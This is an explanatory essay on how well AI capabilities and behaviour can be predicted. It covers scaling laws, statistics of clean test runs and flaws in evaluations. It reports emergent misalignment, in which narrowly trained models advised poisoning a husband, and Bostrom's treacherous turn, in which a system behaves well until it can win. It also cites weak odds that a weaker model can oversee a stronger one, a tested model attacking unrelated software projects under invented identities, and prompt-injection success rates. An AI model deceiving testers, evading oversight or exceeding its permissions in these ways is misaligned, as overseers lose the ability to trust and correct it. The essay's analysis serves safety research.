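OpenAI used models built with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict GPT-4's pass rate on groups of problems of different difficulty. Most of the predictions were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the method requires small models to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. If no existing model has an ability even slightly, this method has nothing to extrapolate from.

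Trends can also reverse. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome was misleading. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict" and hoped to register forecasts for more of them before future training runs.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one research project and a clean one in another, which had presented the questions differently. Some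 of the irregularity may come from poor measurement. A reading test that seemed to show no trend did show one when the models covered a wider range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques could overcome some of these problems, and there has been progress. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to predict how accuracy on a task will develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, and it worked on families of models that were not in its training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows simple power laws when researchers control the training conditions, but also that later training brings out very different abilities in models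 that used similar amounts of computation. All of this work predicts scores on existing tests, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI has now published some of its own record. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers should track loss publicly and agree on common limits based partly on it. The table below gives his figures for loss on OpenAI's internal code. The middle column converts each loss into a typical probability for the right token (a geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

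| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities |

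The change from 40% to 47% gives no sign that a model will begin to solve problems that mathematicians have worked on for years. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these points. He doesn't know what will appear at the next point, and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for it today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

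The record may even overstate how well the loss predicts capabilities. thezvi notes that OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models became far more capable in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before they answer, and Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning does not lower the loss. Someone who had correctly predicted the loss in 2023 would therefore have expected capabilities to barely improve. Lower losses and new abilities might also be correlated partly because everything about the models was improving at the same time.

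One way to test whether loss predicts abilities would be to compare models from different companies that have the same loss. Microsoft has measured the loss of its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, and the result, 0.819, is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the two models had very different abilities after similar further training, loss would be a poor guide even to what existing models can do. If their abilities were similar, developers could at least treat the first model to reach a given loss as a warning about the next one to reach it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides some earlier evidence for this, reporting that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the loss falls below a certain threshold. But developers can locate that threshold only after a model has crossed it.

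### A change in behaviour that nobody was looking for

A developer has to predict what a system will tend to do as well as what it can do. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, trained models to write insecure computer code and got a result they had not been looking for. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned the flaw or harm, or discussed politics, people or AI.

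The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. The researchers were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, so they asked it to rate its alignment, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. This prompted them to ask it ordinary questions. It answered that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to put antifreeze in his muffins. Its answers were clearly misaligned 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and Betley called its discovery a "totally accidental finding".

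It is easy to exaggerate how surprising a result was after learning it, so Truthful AI surveyed other researchers before publication. According to Evans, the team showed them a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey did not ask for forecasts that we could score, so we can't use it to judge how well calibrated they were, but it is evidence against the idea that experts already knew about the effect and just hadn't written it down.

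The researchers also tried smaller models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. A developer who tested the training on the small model first to save money would probably have concluded that the training was harmless.

The effect is now much better understood. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects as ordinary as car maintenance, or with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Inside the models they found patterns of activity corresponding to unpleasant characters, which GPT-4o seems to have learned from its original training text. Strengthening one pattern, a "toxic persona", made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment. Further training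 on about 200 harmless examples was enough to restore a model trained on insecure code.

Some evidence suggests that developers could have predicted part of this. The toxic persona sometimes became visible before the misaligned answers did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to the test questions alone, measured before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the spread from bad code to bad character is surprising, given how similar the two already are inside the original model. But these methods came after the accident and rely on knowing which behaviour to look for. They can help a developer avoid the same accident, though we do not yet know how many other surprises of this kind there will be.

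### Behaviour that changes once the system has power

In all these cases, people could at least observe the surprise and learn from it. Several writers argue that people will be unable to do this when a mistake would do the most harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with ours and is intelligent enough to understand its position. While it is weak, open conflict would get it shut down or retrained, so the best way to achieve its goals is to cooperate. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer needs to cooperate, and it acts on its goals without warning. Until then it behaves as a system with good goals would, so we can learn little from its good behaviour about which kind of system we have. Bostrom adds that more intelligent systems make fewer clumsy mistakes, and the falling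 accident rate could mislead people into concluding that smarter AI is safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide the development of AI into "before" and "after" the point at which a system that turned against people would succeed. Before that point, the system would fail and people could study what went wrong. All experiments have to take place before, but the methods have to work after, on the first attempt. They compare this to planning a delivery with Newton's physics. At a hundredth of the speed of light, which is far faster than any spacecraft has flown, Newton's formula for the energy needed to bring a parcel up to speed is wrong by less than one part in 10,000. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the energy needed is more than three times what the formula gives. Engineers who knew only Newton's physics could confirm the formula in thousands of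 slower deliveries and still fail on their first very fast one.

This can happen without deception. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the "King Lear problem" in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). Shakespeare's king divides his realm between the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn against him once he has no power left. An AI system might really be well behaved while people are in charge, and nobody, perhaps not even the system, would know how it would act if they weren't. Karnofsky's "lab mice problem" is that the systems we can safely study may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, which is also the difficulty behind Amodei's comparison with experiments on bacteria. More capable models have reduced the lab mice problem but not the King Lear problem, since no AI system has yet been in a position to take power from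 people.

These worries create a dilemma for testers, which Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues describe in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They consider agents that plan over long periods to get as much reward as possible. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its reward. Testers could give it a real opportunity to do so, but that would be dangerous. If they give it no real opportunity, an agent that recognises this has nothing to gain from misbehaving, so the test is uninformative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

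Testers might compromise by offering a real but small opportunity, such as a chance to steal a little money. This would catch an impatient agent, but a patient one that expected a better opportunity later would decline and so appear honest. The dilemma is weaker for systems that cannot tell a good simulation from reality or do not plan far ahead. A lot of useful testing is therefore possible today, but the scope for it shrinks as models improve.

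### How far evidence can carry across the gap

People who accept that humanity may get only one attempt at aligning advanced AI can still disagree about how much they can learn beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but disagreed that researchers can learn little from earlier experiments and failures. For instance, they can deliberately create alignment failures in weaker models and see which methods correct them. He saw the greater danger as institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system.

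In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a single critical attempt. One AI system could take over the world on its own only if people let it become much more powerful than everyone else, including other AI systems, and people might be able to prevent that. It is harder to prevent a situation in which many systems could take over by acting together, but they would have to cooperate, or at least all go wrong at about the same time. This is reassuring if the systems differ from one another, but less so if they are thousands of copies of one model, because the copies would share any flaw.

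In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith sets out what it would take to generalise from safe situations to dangerous ones. Developers would first make sure that a system follows instructions when it has no real chance of doing great harm. They would then rule out that it is only pretending to be compliant. Next they would study how its behaviour carries over between kinds of situation, until they could trust their predictions for the dangerous ones. Finally, the instructions would have to forbid the dangerous behaviour.

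Carlsmith's plan depends mostly on ruling out pretence. If the system isn't trying to mislead anyone, the remaining question is an ordinary scientific one, like predicting the loss of a large model from small ones. But the plan meets Bostrom's argument only if developers can detect pretence by some means other than watching how the system behaves.

Small steps might help with this. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, a safety method that worked on the last one has to keep working through only a small change. People can also use the previous system, which they already know well, to help monitor the new one. A system that tries to deceive people would probably do so badly at first, and they would catch it. In the delivery example, engineers who increased the speed gradually and measured carefully would find at a tenth of the speed of light that the true energy was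 about 0.75% higher than Newton's formula predicts. That small discrepancy would be enough to show that something was wrong with the theory long before a parcel went missing.

A gradual approach gives people more chances to learn, but for AI it is uncertain whether the steps will be small and whether anyone will notice the discrepancies. A step that looks small on a chart may have a large effect. OpenAI expects that as the loss approaches its unknown minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A careful engineer wants to find discrepancies, but a company in a race may prefer to blame the measurement, or to train the model until the symptom goes away, without learning what caused the discrepancy.

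*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker model can keep a stronger one in check as the gap between them grows. The estimates are based on games played by language models, with the gap measured in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A chess player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. At that gap, the overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about finding hidden liars), 10.0% in a search for flaws planted in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still for larger gaps.

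Games are a simplified substitute for real oversight, where the overseer may have advantages such as access to the other system's internal activity or the power to switch it off. But an overseer that succeeds 10% of the time would still be useless against a system that needs to succeed only once. The result supports small steps, but it also means a company moving from one generation to the next in a single large step can't assume the old model can supervise the new one.

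### What computability theory rules out

A mathematical argument seems to rule out prediction altogether. Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will harm people. They build on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide for every program and input whether the program will ever stop.

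Turing's result can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a program called Halts could always determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Halts returns yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it returns no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore stops if Halts returns that it won't, and runs forever if Halts returns that it will. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

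No program can determine, for every program, whether it would hurt people. Suppose one could, and call it Harm. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in a sealed simulation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful. This new program hurts people exactly when T stops on I. Harm could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which Turing showed no program can do.

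The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for all possible programs, including ones written to defeat it. Nobody needs such a checker to trust one particular system. Despite Turing's theorem, we know that a program that adds two numbers and prints the result will stop. A checker can also answer "I can't tell", and a cautious developer can refuse to run any program that gets this answer. The developer will then reject some safe programs, but can rewrite them in a form that is easier to check.

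Engineers already work this way. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The team designed seL4 from the start so that they could prove things about it. Nobody has designed a frontier model this way, and "harms people" is as hard to express in mathematics as "beneficial".

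## How much confidence can a run of tests without failure give?

Nobody can yet prove a frontier model harmless the way researchers proved seL4 correct, so developers mostly rely on tests. If the failure they fear never occurs in 1,000 tests, they can calculate how much they have learned about how often it will occur in use. For failures that have to be extremely rare, they have learned surprisingly little.

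### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n trials with probability

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which only 5% of runs would be clean. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

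p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or about one failure in 333 tasks. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions every day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would produce 3 million failures daily. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests without a failure cannot establish that.

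The 95% is not yet the probability that the failure rate is below the bound. It only means that if the rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such runs would be clean. Imagine a laboratory that receives 100 systems, of which 99 fail on 0.5% of tasks and one never fails. A bad system gets through 1,000 tests with a probability of about 0.7%, so the chance that a system with a clean record is nevertheless one of the bad ones is

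(99 × 0.0067) / (99 × 0.0067 + 1) ≈ 40%

although its failure rate is above the 0.3% bound. The calculation needs to include how common bad systems were to begin with.

If we know nothing about a system's failure rate before testing it, we might treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without failure, the chance that the next n will also be free of failure is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than a half when n is large. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, without other information, the best prediction is that a system that has run for n hours without failing has about even odds of running for another n.

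### Failures that must be extremely rare

In civil aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure of a critical system is at most one in a billion flight hours (10^−9 per hour). By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without failure to support this target, which is about 340,000 years. The target is not absurdly strict, because even a low failure rate adds up across a fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that if a critical system just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

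Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered a system that fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, they would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies. Copying software has become much cheaper since then. A million copies running for 3,000 hours each, or about four months, would accumulate 3 billion hours.

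But those copies all share the program's faults. If the program contains a counter that overflows after 200 days of continuous running, none of the million copies would show the fault in four months, and all of them would fail together on day 200. The tests would also miss any fault that appears only in a situation they don't include. Running more copies adds hours of testing, but it covers a wider range of conditions only if the testers vary the conditions.

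Engineers have tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write different programs for the same job and using the output that most of the programs agree on. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers find the same problems difficult. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

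Testing can also easily miss such a dependence. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent ones should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure. Developers who use one AI model to check another have a similar problem when both models learned from much the same data.

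Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem either, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long run without failure to rule this out with high confidence.

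The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse than that average (cited in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, 2022). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years, and by then the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with machine learning in safety-relevant roles, still calls demonstration by mileage alone infeasible. It favours Bayesian methods, which combine test results with other evidence.

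### What people knew before the tests

Bayesian methods start from a prior, the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing the new evidence. A good prior can greatly reduce the amount of test driving needed. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough, instead of 275 million, if people were already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. But that is a very strong belief to hold about a new car, and 69 million miles is still a lot of driving.

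Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest claim, about the chance that a system will get through the next period without a mishap. A decision-maker mainly needs to know this chance before extending the system's use, and can estimate the lifetime failure rate later. The calculation uses only one prior, the probability P that the system has no relevant fault and so will never fail. If it does have a fault, they assume whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction, so nobody has to guess the rate. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

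Let q be the failure rate of a faulty system. After n clean tasks, the chance of m more is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Take P = 0.9 and ask about another n tasks, so that m = n. If we write x for (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system would have passed the first n tasks, this becomes

R = (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

A system that fails often is not much of a worry, because it would almost certainly have failed already. One that hardly ever fails is not much of a worry either, because it will probably get through the next n tasks too. The worst case lies in between, at x ≈ 0.487, where a faulty system has about an even chance of passing the first n tasks and about an even chance of failing in the next n. There

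R = 0.9237 / 0.9487 ≈ 97.4%

For 10n more tasks, x² becomes x^11. The worst case moves to x ≈ 0.781, which corresponds to a rarer fault, and R falls to about 92.7%. Uncertainty about which of several failure rates a faulty system has cannot lower R further.

The following table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior probability that the system never fails | Worst-case chance of n more clean tasks | 10n more | 100n more |
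|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The clean run helps most with predictions about a future of similar length. For a future 100 times as long, each figure is barely above the prior, so the confidence comes almost entirely from what people believed before the tests. If the prior is zero, the worst-case chance is zero in every column, however large n is.

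So the source of the 90% matters a great deal. In aviation it comes from examining the design, analysing what could go wrong, and checking that the program does what its specification requires. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI systems that learn from examples, because people cannot follow how such systems work internally. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) they add that the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined rely on weak methods such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. These methods may be adequate for everyday products, but critical systems require confidence orders of magnitude higher.

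Even experts who can inspect a design have been badly wrong in judging a system safe enough to operate. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, and that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

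A prior of 90% confidence that a system will never fail is plausible for a simple safety device in a controlled setting, such as the emergency brake of a self-driving crane in a factory. Bishop and colleagues do not expect that much confidence in a car for ordinary roads, and it is even harder to justify for a frontier model. An assessor could claim instead that the failure rate is very probably below some small number, but this limits what a run without failure can show. If the claim is only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the worst-case prediction will still be based on a rate of 1 in 1,000 even after a billion tasks without failure. To do better, developers need other evidence that the rate is lower.

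### Extending use in steps

The worked example supports extending use in proportion to the number of tasks already completed without failure. A developer with 10,000 clean tasks and a justified 90% prior can allow 10,000 more at a risk of at most 2.6%. Allowing 100,000 more at once would raise the maximum risk to 7.3%. If the next 10,000 tasks are also clean, the developer can then allow another 20,000 at the same maximum risk of 2.6%.

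In an example with test cars, Bishop and colleagues require 90% confidence that no accident will happen in the next period. With an 80% prior, a clean record supports about three times as much further driving. A company could therefore run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there were no accidents, those 13 car-months would support another 39, so the nine cars could continue for a little over four months before anyone had to decide again.

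A clean record supports a shorter period of future use if use is growing. With a somewhat stronger prior, one clean year for a fleet of constant size supports another five years at 95% confidence, by which time total use has increased sixfold. If the fleet grows by the same number of cars each month, total use rises with the square of time, and one clean year supports only about 1.45 more years. The use of AI models can grow faster still. If it doubled every three months, total use would increase sixfold in less than eight months, so a clean record of any length would support less than eight more months.

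Under the model's assumptions, a faulty system has the same chance of failing at least once in the next 100,000 tasks whether the developer allows them all at once or in ten batches. Batches let the developer stop after a failure, and look at near misses and other evidence before each extension. This helps a lot if the first failure is survivable and someone notices it, but much less if the first failure is catastrophic.

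Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a criticism by the engineer Philip Koopman, who objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience but accepts it when there is a justified prior. They concede that the earliest users bear the greatest risk, but consider this ethical as long as that risk is already tolerable. A single mishap ends the process, because it shows that the system can fail. If a car was supposed to go 100 million kilometres between serious accidents, one in the first 100,000 would be a good reason to lose confidence.

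### Learning more from each test

Testers can also learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a system fails only in situations that make up 1 in 1,000 of its tasks, and fails in 1% of those, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary tests, it would meet about 10 dangerous situations and probably pass them all. If the testers ran all 10,000 tests on dangerous situations, they would see about 100 failures. They could then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the 1% failure rate by the share of such situations in ordinary use.

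This is a simple form of importance sampling. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* reports that it gave tighter bounds on the failure rate than random testing for a car's cruise control and a small drone. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends keeping part of the tests in ordinary conditions, in case the testers are wrong about which situations are dangerous. The testers also need to know how often the dangerous situations occur in use. They can look this up for a crossing in heavy fog, but nobody has comparable data on how often an AI agent will find an unguarded password.

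Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the fact that a language model's answers to the same query vary. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Asking once and seeing no failure reveals little about this probability. Testers can measure how close each query came to causing a failure by asking it repeatedly or by reading the probabilities directly from the model.

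Jones and colleagues then look at the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds, which is roughly what the worst of n queries will reach. They found that for large n it often follows a power law,

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−s)

with constants A and s that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. For an invented example, say the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, the worst of 10,000 queries will reach about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Testers who asked the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen nothing.

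To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the remaining queries. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than judging every possible answer but underestimates how often a model gives useful instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its extreme end.

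They also tested whether instructions that gave a model a job, such as sales or medical assistant, would lead it to seek power or resist being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a worrying answer from two options may not act that way when doing real work.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when 900 tests without failure can only give an upper bound of 1 in 300 on the failure rate. The method also shows how small risks add up over many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one will produce them is about 63%.

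But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and real use can involve a million times as many queries as the test set, or more. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but have not shown that it does. They also assumed that users draw their queries from the same distribution as the testers and do not learn from failed attempts. Finally, the method needs some sign of the behaviour in the test set. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase, the elicitation probability may be almost zero on every query without the phrase, and the queries with it will not lie on the line.

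### Where advanced AI strains the assumptions

A thousand tests may count as far fewer if they are not independent. Suppose testers write 10 scenarios and make 100 variants of each by changing names and details. If a model behaves the same way in every variant of a scenario, they have effectively run 10 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%. Failures in use can also cluster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a swarm, and when copies of a model exchange messages, one copy's mistake can spread to the rest.

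Tests also have to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Engineers can at least describe the environment of a flight control system, but users of a general-purpose AI model keep finding new uses for it, and some deliberately look for what the testers missed.

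Bloomfield and Rushby point out that whoever marks the tests must also be right. For an aircraft the result is usually clear, but an AI agent may leave a subtle flaw in 10,000 lines of code. If the marker notices only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If nobody knows what share the marker notices, a run without observed failures gives no bound.

The system must also stay the same. Developers frequently retrain their models, and even narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated areas, as in emergent misalignment. Some methods carry over evidence from before a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that does this for driverless cars, but only when there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next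 can also change without retraining.

Ordinary software has all of these problems to some extent, but an AI system might also choose when to fail. A faulty brake controller fails whenever the triggering conditions arise, whether or not an engineer is watching. A system waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass every test it recognised, just as a safe one would. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that a system was waiting in this way should therefore still think so after it passes a million tests that such a system would recognise.

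The bootstrapping formula fails here because it uses the same failure rate for past and future tasks. If there is a 90% chance that a system is safe and a 10% chance that it will misbehave as soon as the tests end, the chance of n more clean tasks is 90%, but the formula gives at least 97.4%. Clean tests are evidence that a system isn't waiting for the tests to end only if a waiting system would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity to misbehave. If it made that mistake once in 1,000 tests, then 3,000 clean tests would reduce an initial 5% probability that the system is waiting to about 0.3%.

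## Do present evaluations measure what they are meant to measure?

When evaluators draw statistical conclusions from a test run with no failures, they assume that testers can tell a pass from a failure and that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Researchers have recently measured how wrong both assumptions can be.

Developers have long used evaluations to justify releasing models. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article on an AI news site, describes the usual argument that a model must be safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. For example, a model that fails a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. The argument worked while models scored badly. But Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions,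 compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Developers can't make this argument about a model that scores highly, though a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. They then have to rely more on tests of how a model tends to behave, which are harder to interpret.

### What a failed test leaves open

Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt was poor, the tools were missing, or the tester gave up after one attempt. A failed test therefore shows only that this much effort did not bring the ability out. A success is more informative because it shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. Researchers therefore say that tests give a lower bound on capability.

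Small changes in the wording of a test can greatly change its results. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models several versions of a set of harmful requests. One model, Qwen2-7B, complied with 30 percentage points more of the requests when the situation was described as hypothetical. A tester who used only the plain requests would have badly underestimated how much harmful help this model gives.

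The results of behavioural tests can also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the exercise, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Real users will word their instructions in many different ways, so neither figure can be taken as the model's true rate.

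Attackers can also keep trying. The testing company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. It estimated that 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing only one attempt per scenario would have made both models look safer. Even developers testing their own models can configure a test wrongly, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on a set of health questions. It corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them.

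Elicitation is never complete, because somebody may later find a better prompt or connect the model to a better tool. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore much more useful if the developer also says what they tried and how that compares with what a determined attacker would try.

### Faulty tasks and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and has to fix the code. Hidden tests written for the original human fix then check the model's work. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress.

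OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function under a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another, the tests covered three faults but the description mentioned only one.

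The flawed problems make up about 16% of the set. If a model without inside knowledge can solve none of them, its highest possible score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But the models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on the project's release notes for a detail missing from the problem. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original repair, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. This contamination weakens even the lower bound, because remembering a repair does not show that a model could have written it.

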